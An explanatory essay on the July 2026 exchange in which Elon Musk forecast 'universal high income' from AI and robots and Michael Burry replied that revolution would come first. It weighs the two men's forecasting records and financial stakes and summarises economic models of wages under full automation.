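# Universal high income or revolution first: the July 2026 exchange between Elon Musk and Michael Burry

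## What Musk, Palihapitiya and Burry said in July 2026

Universal high income is Elon Musk's name for a payment that would give everyone a high standard of living, which he expects artificial intelligence (AI) and robots to make possible. In early July 2026 he repeated this forecast on the social network X, in reply to an essay by the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, and added that work would be optional. Michael Burry, another investor, replied to Musk, "False" and "There will be revolution first." Neither man gave reasons for his forecast. Readers have recognized two old forecasts about automation in the exchange, that machines will make everyone comfortable and that they will leave so many people without a living that the political order breaks down.

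Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. His net worth passed $1.1 trillion when SpaceX listed on the stock market in June (Fortune, 2026). By 1 July, the day before his reply to Palihapitiya, it had dropped below $1 trillion for the first time, according to Gioino (2026) in *Elon Musk said money doesn’t matter. Then he rolled out X Money*. Palihapitiya is a former Facebook executive who heads the investment firm Social Capital and co-hosts the podcast *All-In*. Constantin (2026), in *Chamath Palihapitiya*, writes that his views are influential in the White House. Burry made his name by betting correctly against the US housing market in the 2008 financial crisis. He had also criticised Tesla's valuation and Musk's proposed $1 trillion pay package in a newsletter post, according to Bloomberg's *Michael Burry Calls Tesla ‘Ridiculously Overvalued’* (2025).

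### The exchange in order

Palihapitiya's essay came first. According to one summary, it was about the falling cost of expertise, presumably meaning what happens once AI makes a doctor's or an engineer's knowledge cheap to buy. No title he published in his newsletter in July matches that subject, so the best guides to his thesis are the summary and what he had told an interviewer the week before.

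Musk replied on Thursday 2 July that AI and robots would be able to do everything, that this would bring universal high income, and that work would be optional. He had said all of this before. *Elon Musk says AI will create a future* (Taylor, 2023) reported nearly the same words from his conversation in November 2023 with Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister: "The AI will be able to do everything", in a future where "no job is needed". He had also used the word "optional" at the U.S.-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington, where he predicted the change would take 10 to 20 years, as Fortune (2026) reported in January.

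Burry replied to Musk's "work will be optional" post within five days. The fullest traceable wording of his reply is in *Universal High Income Sounds Wonderful Until You Ask Who Signs the Check* (Ballan, 2026), which Danny Ballan, a podcaster and essayist in Lebanon, wrote in late August. According to Ballan, Burry first replied with the single word "False" and then with "There will be revolution first." Ballan quotes no reasoning from him. An early press report, International Business Times UK's *'There Will Be Revolution First'* (2026), was published on Tuesday 7 July and dated the clash to "this week", so Burry may have replied a few days after Musk posted.

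The summary that accompanied that report described Burry as warning of "potential societal upheaval", which is much milder than what he wrote. His sentence did not include "potential", and a revolution, the forced replacement of a political order through mass mobilisation, is far rarer than social unrest. Unrest covers riots, strikes, mass protest and political violence, and can last for years without changing a country's rulers or constitution.

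Some machine-written summaries make the opposite mistake and attribute an argument from history to Burry, but no statement traceable to him contains one. He may well have such an argument, but in the exchange he gave only a verdict and a forecast.

### Did Musk endorse Palihapitiya's thesis?

The common account that Musk endorsed what Palihapitiya wrote is hard to reconcile with an interview Palihapitiya gave to Axios, the American news site, in the last week of June. In it, he dismissed the "AI job apocalypse" as an "incredible headline" that ignored history. When his interviewer, Dan Primack, suggested that a robot might one day crawl under the sink and do the plumber's job, Palihapitiya asked who would then run the plumbing business, or the robotics company. He said past technologies had multiplied the number of tasks a person gets through in a day, and he expected that to continue: "35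 things now goes to 300 things over the next thousand years".

A week before the exchange, Palihapitiya was forecasting more human activity, and Musk then replied to him with a forecast that nobody would need to do any. Musk could still have agreed with the premise that expertise will get very cheap. From the same fall in price, one person may conclude that people will use far more expertise and find new things to do with it, while another may conclude that experts will no longer need to work.

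The two positions can be read more charitably as compatible. "Optional" is weaker than "ended", and Musk's comparison is with growing vegetables in the backyard, which some people do even though shops sell them. Palihapitiya spoke of "more ways in which we allocate time", which could include hobbies as well as jobs, so his 300 things may be mostly hobbies.

The rest of the interview makes this difficult to believe, though. Primack said he worried that his 15-year-old daughter's generation would have a rockier path to stable employment, and Palihapitiya asked whether he thought "she's just going to be unemployed and a ward of the state?" He evidently meant this as an outcome no sensible person expects. Yet under universal high income as Musk describes it, everyone would live on cheques from the federal government, and that is the good outcome. The claim that work will be optional is therefore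 Musk's own. He had been making it, or something very close to it, since 2023, and nothing Palihapitiya is on record as saying that summer supports it.

### Basic income and high income

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every person, without a work or means test, that is large enough to cover basic needs. Unemployment benefit is not a UBI because it goes only to people without jobs, food stamps are not because they are not cash, and a one-off stimulus cheque is not because it is not regular. UBI is meant to guarantee everyone a minimum income. Most recipients would still earn wages, and a government could in principle fund it by taxing an economy much like today's.

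Universal high income (UHI) is larger than universal basic income (UBI), so it also has a different purpose. It is meant to replace wages, at a level most wage earners never reach. At a Paris technology conference in 2024, Musk said he expected "universal high income—not universal base income" and "no shortage of goods or services" (Fortune, 2024). Today's output could not pay for this, so UHI depends on a technical forecast about AI, whereas a person who thinks AI is overrated can still favour UBI.

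Beyond this the idea is vague. Fortune (2026) noted in February that Musk pictures a payment, usually from the government and without conditions, but has said little else about how it would look. He has since put forward at least two different mechanisms. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) summarised one, in which the federal government sends out cheques and robots produce so much that prices do not rise when everyone spends the money. Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”* described the other in April, in which robots and AI bring costs down so far that everybody can afford the good life. Someone with no wage, savings or cheque cannot buy a loaf of bread even at a tenth of its present price, so the second mechanism still needs the first, or something like it, for anyone whose only asset was their labour.

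Universal basic income and universal high income are easily confused. Semafor links Musk's phrase "the unemployment caused by AI" to universal basic income, but according to Ballan, Musk was writing about universal *high* income when he called federal cheques the best way to deal with that unemployment.

The statements by Musk that Ballan collects give no figure for a universal high income. When someone on X asked how everyone could afford a penthouse, Musk answered that everyone could have one if they wanted. A penthouse is an awkward example because it is partly a positional good, one that cannot be made abundant because its value lies in scarcity or rank. Even if robots built a great many apartments, only some could be on the top floor overlooking the same park.

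Musk also expects money itself to lose its purpose. Fortune recounted on the day of the SpaceX listing that when the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked him whether money was starting to have less value just as he was becoming a multi-trillionaire, Musk replied "Yeah, pretty much". His model is the Culture, the far-future civilisation in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels, which has no currency and therefore no incomes. This seems to conflict with the idea of a universal high income. Ballan reconciles the statements by treating the cheques as an interim measure, which is probably the most charitable reading.

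### The claims inside the exchange

Musk's reply packs four forecasts into a few words, and Burry's adds a fifth. They call for quite different kinds of evidence.

1. *Machines will be able to do everything.* The strict form of this is full automation, a state in which machines can do every task that people are paid for, at no higher cost. The condition about cost is easy to forget. A robot that could clean a hotel room for $90 would not displace a cleaner who does it for $15. Musk wrote only about ability.

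2. *This will yield a high income.* Output per person has to rise far above its present level. Musk wrote in April of an economy several orders of magnitude larger than today's, and each order of magnitude is a factor of ten. This is a claim about totals, and it could come true with all of the gain in very few hands.

3. *Everyone will get it.* Here the forecast turns into politics, since somebody has to levy the taxes, or own the machines, and then hand out the money. Ballan complains that Musk's predictions are all in the passive voice. Strictly speaking "work will be optional" is not a passive, but he is right that hardly anyone in these predictions does anything. The exception is the federal government, which raises the question of who counts as everyone. Ballan asks who would issue the cheque in Bangladesh or Kenya. Musk has also called AI and robotics the only way to solve global poverty,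 so he can hardly mean Americans alone.

4. *Work will become optional.* For whom? Musk means the worker, who will be able to live well without a wage. The economist Anton Korinek has used the same word for the other side of the bargain: if the pursuit of human-level AI succeeds, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy", in a remark that Fortune (2026) quoted in May. Employers would no longer need people. The two conditions can come apart. A lottery winner has optional work in an economy that still needs workers, while a laid-off typist with rent to pay lives in an economy that finds typists optional and cannot treat a job that way herself.

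5. *Revolution will come before any of this.* Burry's claim is about order in time, and the evidence for it has to come from what people have done when they lost their livelihoods, or feared that they would.

Each of Musk's four forecasts depends to some degree on the ones before it, but none follows automatically from them. The chance that all four come true can be no higher than the chance of the least likely one, and is usually lower. If each had an 80% chance of coming true once the earlier ones had, the chance of all four would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. In 2024 Musk put 80% on his "benign scenario" as a whole, with no jobs, high income for all and no shortages. Spread evenly over the four forecasts, that implies roughly 95% confidence in each given the earlier ones, including the political forecast.

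### What "False" might deny

Burry called the chain of claims false, which means he thinks at least one of them fails, but he did not say which. His disagreement with Musk would be very different depending on which he rejects.

Burry may have meant that the machines will fall short of Musk's forecast. In another reply to Musk in 2026, under a chart that showed AI overtaking human intelligence sooner than people expect, Burry wrote "cart before monkey robot people" and added that no one had invented AI, according to Stocktwits' *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Putting ‘Cart Before Monkey’ With Optimus AI Hype*. (Optimus is Tesla's humanoid robot.) If he thinks AI does not yet exist, he has an obvious reason to reject a forecast that it will do everything. Doubt about the machines would also fit his low opinion of Tesla as an investment. But this reading doesn't explain the revolution in his second sentence.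 The cause could be partial automation, with machines good enough to take many jobs but too limited to make anyone rich except their owners. It could also be something else, such as a financial crash.

Burry may instead have meant that the robots will arrive and create real wealth, but most people will see little of it and revolt. This reading makes the best sense of his two sentences together, and it is probably how most readers understood them. But Burry did not make that argument. Others have made it at length, and whether it is right depends on their reasons.

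On the narrowest reading, Burry was denying only Musk's last statement, that work will be optional. Ballan describes "False" as an answer to that specific post. Burry would then have meant that people will still need jobs, whatever machines can do. If so, he and Palihapitiya agreed about work that week and Musk disagreed with both, although most accounts present the discussion as Musk and Palihapitiya against Burry.

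Finally, he may have been objecting that Musk left out an upheaval along the way. "First" normally implies that something comes second, so "There will be revolution first", read literally, allows that universal high income does arrive after a revolution. The two forecasts would then be compatible, since a revolution in 2035 and generous cheques in 2040 would make both men right. "False" is an odd word for a forecast that one expects to come true late, which counts against this reading, though people often word their posts on X loosely.

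### What "first" might mean

The second sentence is also ambiguous, and its meaning affects what would count as evidence. If the revolution comes before full automation, when some people have lost their jobs but most have not, today's figures on employment and protest would be early evidence. If it comes after full automation but before the payments, we can learn very little from those figures, because no society has ever been in that position. If the revolution causes the payments, by forcing the owners of the machines to share, then Burry was describing how Musk's universal high income would come about.

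"First" also has an idiomatic use. Someone who says "I'd resign first" means that they won't do the thing, not that they will resign and then do it. Read this way, Burry's two sentences are consistent. He would mean that universal high income is not coming and that a revolution is more likely. This is the most natural reading in ordinary speech. It makes his forecast a comparison of two probabilities, both of which could be low.

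He also did not write that AI would cause the revolution. Almost everyone has inferred that he meant this, which is understandable given the post he was answering.

Burry's prediction of "revolution first" is hard to disprove. He named no date or country, and the prediction fails only if universal high income arrives without a revolution before it. As long as neither happens, it stays open, possibly forever. Musk's forecast does have a time limit, since 10 to 20 years from his appearance in Washington runs out in the mid-2040s.

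## The forecasting records and financial interests of Musk and Burry

Neither man gave reasons in July 2026, so anyone who believed one of them was taking his word for it. How much weight his word deserves depends partly on how often he had been right about such things before and what he stood to gain if people believed him. Both men have long public records, and both had a financial stake in the answer at the time.

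### How Musk's forecast changed, 2017 to 2026

Musk's early forecast was gloomier. At the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2017, he said that robots would do more and more jobs better than people could, and that a universal basic income would probably become necessary. He said he expected this but did not want it, and he worried that people whose labour nobody needed would struggle to find meaning. Tesla had no humanoid robot at the time.

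By November 2023 Musk was predicting a high income instead of a basic one. "We won't have universal basic income, we'll have universal high income," he told Sunak in London, as Taylor reported. He gave no date. He thought everyone would benefit because everyone would have access to the technology, which would make it "an equalizer". This argument is weak because access to a product is not an income, and hardly anyone makes a living from a search engine even though nearly everyone in a rich country has access to one. He also hedged more than he does now, comparing AI to a genie in the kind of story that tends to end badly.

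Musk later put a date on the change, saying in Washington in November 2025 that it would take 10 to 20 years, or until between 2035 and 2045. In April 2026 he named the federal government as the payer. In July 2026 he said in *The Economist* that money would not matter by 2036, which is close to the early end of his range.

On 29 September Musk repeated the forecast outside the West Wing, beside President Trump. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare* that Musk called an "age of abundance" with a universal high income the most likely outcome, and promised everyone in the world better medical care than anyone present had, including himself. "Not if they haven't got a job," a reporter called back. Musk answered, "Well, jobs are going to change. Jobs have always changed," and recalled the buildings full of people who calculated bank interest by hand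 before computers took over.

This is an odd answer from Musk, because if everyone had a high income without needing a job, they could pay for the doctor and the reporter's objection would disappear. He instead gave the traditional reassurance that new jobs replace old ones, which is roughly what Palihapitiya had told Axios in June. People answer shouted questions badly, so one reply is weak evidence that he has changed his mind. But the two positions call for different policies, with retraining needed if jobs are expected to change and cash payments if they are expected to disappear.

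Musk's newest forecast is more pessimistic again. In an interview that appeared on Sunday 6 December, he argued that only "superintelligence robots" could save the United States and other countries from "total societal collapse", as Welch (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Claims Only 'Superintelligence Robots' Can Prevent 'Total Societal Collapse'*. He was talking about the national debt, and called the robots "the only solution to not going bankrupt". In April he had wanted the federal government to send cheques to people whom AI put out of work. If the same government will go bankrupt without robots, the cheques are safe only if robots create a great deal of wealth before they create much unemployment, and Burry disputed that order of events.

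Musk has consistently held that machines will do most of the work and that people will need an income from somewhere else. His predictions have changed in the size of the income, the date and the tone. Tesla announced its humanoid robot, Optimus, in August 2021, after Musk predicted a universal basic income in Dubai and before he predicted a universal high income in London. He may have revised his prediction because he had robots to sell, or because he had come to expect more of machines.

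### His dates for cars and robots

Musk has made many promises with deadlines, which are a better test of his forecasting than his remarks about abundance. The table scores eight of them. The oldest two are famous. The three from October 2025 come from Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), a summary and transcript of a Tesla earnings call, and Longport recorded the larger goal that one of them replaced. *Optimus量产延期，进厂干活的时间表又要推迟了？* (尝鲜派, 2026), a Chinese financial column, recounts the 2025 robot target and Musk's admission a year later. The latest date for robot deliveries comes from Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026).

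| Promise | Made | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | October 2016 | End of 2017 | Tesla made no such drive |
| More than a million robotaxis on the road | April 2019 | 2020 | Tesla had none until June 2025, when it started with a few cars in Austin |
| Optimus in high production for other companies, "hopefully" | July 2024 | 2026 | Musk now expects the first outside deliveries around the end of 2027 (Lambert) |
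| About 10,000 Optimus robots | January 2025 | End of 2025 | In January 2026 Musk conceded that none was doing useful factory work (尝鲜派) |
| Robotaxis within reach of half the US population | July 2025 | End of 2025 | Musk cut the goal in October 2025 (Longport) |
| Robotaxis in 8 to 10 metropolitan areas | October 2025 | End of 2025 | Tesla reported seven in its update for the second quarter of 2026 |
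| No safety drivers in parts of Austin | October 2025 | End of 2025 | The first such rides came in January 2026 |
| An Optimus production line starts up | October 2025 | End of 2026 | It was running by October 2026 (Lambert) |

One of the eight promises came true on time, and another came true about three weeks late. The missed promise of a million robotaxis referred to customers' own cars, which a software update would turn into taxis overnight. When Musk gave the figure of 10,000 robots, which Tesla also missed, he said the company would probably not reach that number exactly, though he expected several thousand.

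The sample is not random either, since people remember Musk's failures better than his successes, and he has delivered things that many experts thought unlikely, such as reusable rockets. Tesla's Model 3 may be a more typical case. Musk promised that Tesla would make 5,000 a week by the end of 2017, and the factory reached that rate six months late, at the end of June 2018.

Musk's promises of October 2025 were his most accurate, but they were about things Tesla had nearly finished, and he had just cut the robotaxi goal back from a much bigger one. His forecast of universal high income is more like his forecast of a million robotaxis, because both are about what machines will do once the hard part of the problem is solved. In April 2019 he allowed about 20 months for the million robotaxis. More than 90 months later there are still not a million, so they have already taken over four and a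 half times as long. If his 10 to 20 years stretched by the same factor, universal high income would arrive between about 2070 and 2115. This estimate deserves little weight because it extrapolates from one case, but it gives an idea of how unreliable his dates can be.

The forecast depends more on Optimus than on the cars, because machines would need hands to do everything. On the October 2026 earnings call, Musk said the robot's hands, durability and AI all still needed work, Lambert reported. He also said the production line in Fremont, California, would take at least a year to reach its planned rate of about 20,000 robots a week. Tesla's report for the quarter gave no figures for robots built, ordered or sold, as 易 (2026) noted in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. On 3 December, Musk told shareholders to expect a useful Optimus, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to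 Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

Twenty thousand robots a week is about a million a year, or one for every 160 American workers. Tesla's long-term target for a second line, in Texas, is ten million a year. At that rate, it would take about 16 years to build one robot for each worker. Robots can work nights, so fewer than one per worker might be enough, and other companies make robots too. But the Texas line would have to reach full production very soon to make much difference by 2036.

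All of this tests only the claim about machines. Musk has almost no record on whether everyone will get the money. The closest is his forecast of savings from the Department of Government Efficiency, the federal cost-cutting effort he led in early 2025. In October 2024 he said it could cut at least $2 trillion from federal spending. By January he was calling $1 trillion a good result, and in April he expected $150 billion. His first estimate was more than 13 times the April figure, even though he had the president's support at the time. A universal high income would require a far larger change to the federal budget.

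### Burry's record

Burry made his name by betting against the American housing market. In 2005, his fund, Scion Capital, started buying credit default swaps on bonds backed by risky home loans. These swaps work like insurance, in that the buyer pays regular premiums and collects if the bond fails. House prices were still rising, so Scion paid premiums for about two years with little return. Investors asked for their money back, and Burry restricted withdrawals. Then the bonds collapsed, and he made more than $700 million for the investors who had stayed. He had read the loan documents and correctly predicted how the losses would happen, but he bet early, and a somewhat longer delay could have ruined the fund.

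Burry's later warnings have a mixed record. In early 2021 he warned of inflation, which reached 9.1% in the United States in June 2022. He held options that would pay if Tesla's share price fell, but no longer had them by October 2021. The price peaked the next month and fell about 65% in 2022. In June 2021 he told small investors to expect the "mother of all crashes". American shares rose for another six months, fell by about a quarter in 2022 and had passed their old peak by early 2024. On 31 January 2023 he posted the single word "Sell." He wrote in March that he had been wrong, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, ended the year about 17% higher than when he posted the warning.

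Burry's predictions are harder to score than Musk's promises because most have no deadline. An undated warning of a crash eventually comes true, since share prices always fall at some point. His claim that "There will be revolution first" also has no date, and it falls outside his demonstrated skill at reading accounts and spotting overpriced assets. About 8.7 million Americans lost their jobs in the crisis he foresaw in 2005, but no revolution followed in the United States.

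Both men tend to predict that things will happen sooner than they do, whether good outcomes in Musk's case or bad ones in Burry's. A claim that one event will happen before another depends on the dates of both, and dates are what each man has forecast least reliably.

### What Burry has written about AI and work

In January 2026 Burry debated AI in a shared online document with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, the text of that debate, is the fullest guide to what Burry may have meant by "False" in his July 2026 exchange with Musk.

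His main argument there was that someone has to pay for AI, and total spending grows at 2% to 4% a year. He wrote, "Economies don't have magically expanding pies. They have arithmetically constrained pies." At 4% a year an economy takes about 59 years to grow tenfold, and at 2% about 116 years. Musk had forecast growth by several orders of magnitude, but even a hundredfold increase would take more than a century at Burry's rates. So Burry had a stated reason to reject the second of Musk's four forecasts, high income, whatever he thought about the machines.

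Patel asked whether this was the "lump of labor" fallacy, the mistaken belief that the amount of work is fixed. Burry replied that new markets do emerge, "but they develop slower than acutely incentivized futurists believe". Patel also pointed out that the technology companies used to compete for advertising, worth about $400 billion a year, and now hope to sell labour, worth tens of trillions. The main disagreement is over whether AI can replace workers or only other software. If it only replaces software, Burry's ceiling looks about right. If it can replace workers, its makers can compete for the whole wage bill, and there is no obvious reason why growth should stay at the rates of an economy that runs on human labour. Burry was extrapolating from such an economy, which is sensible until AI replaces workers as Musk predicts.

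He did not expect mass unemployment. Asked what would make him reconsider, he said he would be shocked to see autonomous AI agents "displacing millions of jobs at the biggest companies". He recalled that earlier industrial change had disrupted work so much that governments extended compulsory schooling to keep young people out of the labour market, and he saw nothing like it now. He thought the largest technology companies might employ fewer engineers in 2035, or not many more, but he attributed this to a "very long downturn" he expected. He wrote of superintelligent AI, "I figure humans will adapt."

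Burry's position in January is hard to reconcile with "There will be revolution first". He may have changed his mind by July, or used "first" only in its idiomatic sense, or had in mind an upheaval that starts in the financial markets. In the debate he warned that if AI chips wear out or become obsolete within two or three years, company earnings would collapse and the private lenders behind the data centres would "get destroyed". Of the mechanisms that might lie behind his July post, he had written most about this one.

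In the debate, Burry's favourite example was a department store that Warren Buffett owned in the 1960s. When the store across the street installed an escalator, Buffett's store had to install one too, and neither made any more money. Burry expected most uses of AI to go the same way. When Patel said that customers would then get the benefit, Burry agreed that they got all of it in the escalator case. This is closer to Musk's picture of cheap goods for everyone than to the popular reading of Burry's post, in which the owners of the robots keep all the wealth and everyone else revolts. However, it does not help customers who have lost their wages.

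Both men say the national debt can be paid off only through fast economic growth. In January Burry said that building small nuclear reactors across the country was the only hope of achieving that growth, and Musk now says the same of robots.

### What each man stands to gain

Musk's financial interest is very large. Most of his fortune is in shares of Tesla and of SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company xAI in 2026. Tesla's shareholders also approved a pay award for him on 6 November 2025, by about 1.89 billion votes to 565 million according to Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025). The two leading advisers to institutional shareholders had recommended voting against it.

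According to the pay consultancy Meridian's *Tesla Shareholders Approve 2025 CEO Performance Award* (2025), Musk can earn about 12% of Tesla in 12 equal parts. For each part, Tesla has to reach a market value milestone, starting at $2 trillion and ending at $8.5 trillion, and one more operational milestone. The operational milestones include delivering a million robots and having a million robotaxis in commercial service. The rest concern car sales, driving software and profits. Musk collects nothing before 2033 and has to stay at Tesla to collect anything.

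Under these terms, reaching one million robots could be worth about $81 billion to Musk. If Tesla met every other target but fell even one robot short, he would lose exactly one part of the award, which is about 35.3 million shares. If Tesla were worth $8.5 trillion, each share would be worth about $2,629, of which he would have to give back $334.

The market-value milestones give Musk a more immediate interest. Share prices depend on what investors expect, so if investors believe that robots will do everything, they bid up Tesla's shares long before robots do much work. Tesla has used the forecast in its appeal to shareholders, describing its goal as "amazing abundance for all" together with "extraordinary value for you as a shareholder".

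Musk also gains if people believe that the wealth will be shared. A company that sells replacements for workers will meet less resistance if the workers expect a generous cheque, and the promise costs him little if the federal government pays. Semafor remarked in April that a universal high income was the least he could do, given how much money Optimus would make him, but he has not offered to fund one. His forecast would have been much more persuasive if he had said that the money should come from a heavy tax on Tesla and SpaceX, because that would have cost him money.

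Money may not be Musk's main motive. According to Meridian, he had made holding at least 25% of the votes a condition of staying at Tesla. Longport reported that in October 2025 he said he felt uneasy about building a "robot army" without "strong influence" over the company. The last of the award shares vest in September 2035, a few months before the year by which he expects money not to matter, so if he is right, the shares would be worth having for their votes.

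Burry's financial interest is smaller than Musk's and opposed to it. About a day before the exchange, he disclosed short positions in Tesla and in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less, so he profits if the price falls and loses if it rises. Every investor Musk persuades therefore hurts Burry's position in Tesla. Burry also sells a newsletter, whose subscribers presumably expect pessimism given its title, *Cassandra Unchained*. In Greek myth, Cassandra was a prophetess who foresaw disasters but whom nobody believed.

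However, Burry called Tesla overvalued before he bet against it. He did so in December 2025, when he said he was not short. People often invest according to what they already believe, so a financial interest can result from an opinion as well as cause it. Musk could make the same defence, since he was predicting mass automation four years before Tesla had a robot to sell.

It is also doubtful that Burry would profit from a real revolution. Tesla shares would surely fall, but he would need a working stock exchange and a solvent broker to collect his gains.

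### Why an interest weakens testimony without refuting it

A statement is evidence for a claim to the extent that the speaker would be more likely to make it if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that universal high income will arrive by 2045, and then hears a neutral expert predict that it will. If such an expert would predict it 80% of the time when it was coming and 20% of the time when it was not, the prediction is four times as likely if universal high income is coming. Hearing the prediction therefore raises the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, and the probability from 20% to 50%.

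Now suppose the speaker owns a robot company and would make the prediction 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. Hearing it multiplies the odds that it is true by only about 1.2, raising the probability from 20% to 23%. These numbers are invented, but similar ones give a similar result. The more likely someone is to make a prediction whether or not it is true, the less its hearers learn from it. A financial interest can make the prediction uninformative, but it can't make the claim less likely than it was before he spoke. It is therefore a mistake to treat Musk's potential profit from belief in universal high income as evidence against it, or to dismiss the risk of revolt because Burry was short.

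Statements against a speaker's interest deserve extra weight for the same reason. Musk had an interest in telling investors in October 2026 that Optimus was ready, but he told them that its hands were not good enough and that it might wear out. That admission deserves more weight than any of his statements about penthouses. Burry made a similar concession in January, after months of arguing that AI shares cost too much. He wrote that many people recommend the skilled trades as safe from AI, but that he was no longer sure, because a householder facing an $800 bill from a plumber or electrician might ask Anthropic's Claude how to do the job.

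## Economic theory: who gains if machines can do all work

Neither man's record is good enough to settle the matter, but several economists have modeled what would happen to output and wages if machines could do every task. They write their assumptions as equations, so readers can trace each result to the assumption behind it. Their models mostly cover the middle of Musk's chain of forecasts, which is whether capable machines would bring a high income and whether everyone would get it, and none of them includes a revolt.

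### How a firm chooses between a person and a machine

Most of these economists start from a task model, in which producing anything takes many tasks. A restaurant dinner, for example, requires growing vegetables, driving them to town, cooking them, carrying the plates and washing up. For each task, a firm uses a person or a machine, whichever costs less per unit of work. In Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the firm uses the machine if its output per hour divided by its hourly rent is at least as large as the worker's output per hour divided by the wage. A dishwashing machine that cleans 300 plates an hour and rents for $6 an hour costs 2 cents a plate. A person who washes 100 plates an hour for $15 an hour costs 15 cents a plate, so the restaurant uses the machine.

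The models also need an assumption about how easily one task can replace another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, a firm can make up for a shortage of one task with more of the others. When σ is below 1, it mostly can't. For example, a restaurant gains little from cooking more dinners if it has too few waiters to serve them. The scarcest tasks are then "weak links" that limit total output, even if everything else becomes plentiful. Most of the models discussed here assume σ is below 1.

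### Why a machine's cost caps the wage

Suppose a robot costs $40,000 and works 5,000 hours a year for four years before it wears out. (All these figures are assumptions, picked for easy arithmetic.) Spread over 20,000 hours, the purchase price comes to $2.00 an hour. The owner has an average of $20,000 tied up in the robot, which at 10% a year adds $0.40 an hour. A kilowatt of electricity adds $0.15. Repairs, software and the occasional human check add another $1.45, bringing the total to $4.00 an hour.

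If the robot works as fast and as well as a person, no firm can afford to pay a person more than $4 an hour for the same task, because rivals with robots would undercut it. If the robot takes twice as long, the maximum wage is $8. If the robot's price halves and it does equal work, the maximum drops to $2.80. Musk expects robots to become very cheap, and the cheaper they get, the less anyone can earn by competing with them.

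For now, workers can escape the wage ceiling by moving to jobs that robots can't do. A warehouse packer replaced by a robot, for example, may find care work at $18 an hour. Under full automation, every job would have a ceiling, so changing jobs would no longer help.

The ceiling on wages depends on what a robot rents for, which can be well above what it costs to build and run. If robots are scarce and a chip factory will pay $30 an hour for one, its owner won't rent it out to pack boxes for $4, so a human packer can ask for up to $30. The shortage protects wages while it lasts, but it also makes robots very profitable, so investors build more of them until the rent falls back towards $4. The rent never falls to zero, so in these models wages don't either, because an hour of human work always saves an hour of machine time that costs money.

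### Wages that rise and then collapse

Korinek, who spoke of labour becoming "optional for the economy", had already worked out with Donghyun Suh how that would affect wages. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by the computing power a machine needs to do them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can.) Adding up a spreadsheet ranks very low, and walking over rough ground ranks surprisingly high. As technology advances, machines become able to do tasks higher in the ranking. Korinek and Suh assume that σ is below 1, that firms compete, and that a unit of capital does as much work as a unit of labour in any task machines can do.

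Whether workers stay scarce depends on the amount of capital per worker (K/L) and the share of tasks that machines can do (Φ). Wages stay above the return on capital as long as K/L is greater than Φ/(1 − Φ). With ten units of capital per unit of labour, the limit is Φ = 10/11, or about 91%. Past that point, wages collapse even though automation is incomplete. So few tasks need a human that some people have to do work machines can do and earn only the return on capital, and competition brings everyone else's wage down to the same level.

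Workers get no warning before wages collapse. Korinek and Suh give an example with ten units of capital per unit of labour and σ at 0.2. Wages rise faster and faster until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% as that share grows from roughly 83% to 91%. According to their formulas, wages peak at nearly seven times their level in an economy with no automation, then return to exactly the no-automation level. A worker near the peak would have seen decades of pay rises, so rising wages are poor evidence that automation will keep benefiting workers. By the end, output is eleven times what it was without automation, and the owners of capital receive ten dollars for every dollar that goes to labour.

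In that example the amount of capital is fixed. If people save and build more machines, the automated tasks produce more, the remaining human tasks become scarcer by comparison, and wages rise. Korinek and Suh describe the outcome as a race between automation and capital accumulation. In their simulations where some tasks always remain for people, wages grow forever if machines take over less than 18% of the remaining human tasks each year. Above that rate, wages fall to the return on capital and stay there. The rate is 1% in their business-as-usual scenario, which resembles the past century.

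They also simulated faster change. If machines can do all work after 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years end, and output growth settles at 18% a year. If machines reach that point in five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI suddenly takes over a large share of tasks, but a long tail of hard tasks remains. Wages collapse there too, but start growing again around year nine, once the economy has built enough machines to make labour scarce again.

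At 18% growth a year, output multiplies by ten in about 14 years, which would be a high income in Musk's sense, at least on average. However, the 14 years begin only when automation is nearly complete, and the growth rate depends on the assumption that each dollar's worth of machines adds 50 cents of output a year. The burst scenario supports Burry's view better, because wages collapse several years before the great increase in output. It could be a starting point for a formal argument for "revolution first", though Burry has never cited it.

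Two of their extensions have opposite effects on wages. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall to the return on capital, even if machines never take over quite every human task. If machines also do scientific research, productivity rises without limit and wages rise with it, even though labour's share of income keeps shrinking. Wages can therefore collapse from their peak and still end up far higher than they are today.

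### Restrepo's world without labour shortages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that machines can do all work if they have enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which need not. Bottleneck work includes producing food and energy, moving goods and advancing science. Supplementary work includes crafts, hospitality and, he suggests, academic economics.

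Machines end up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, because any kind left entirely to humans would hold up everything else. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, because so many are available at such low wages that compute is more valuable elsewhere.

Computers and workers make each other more valuable before AGI, but afterwards their contributions just add up. Leaving supplementary work aside, output then equals A × (compute + human work), where A is the output from one unit of compute and human work is measured by the compute needed to replace it. A worker's wage equals the value of that compute. As compute grows and the number of people doesn't, the labour share (the part of national income that people receive for work) falls towards zero.

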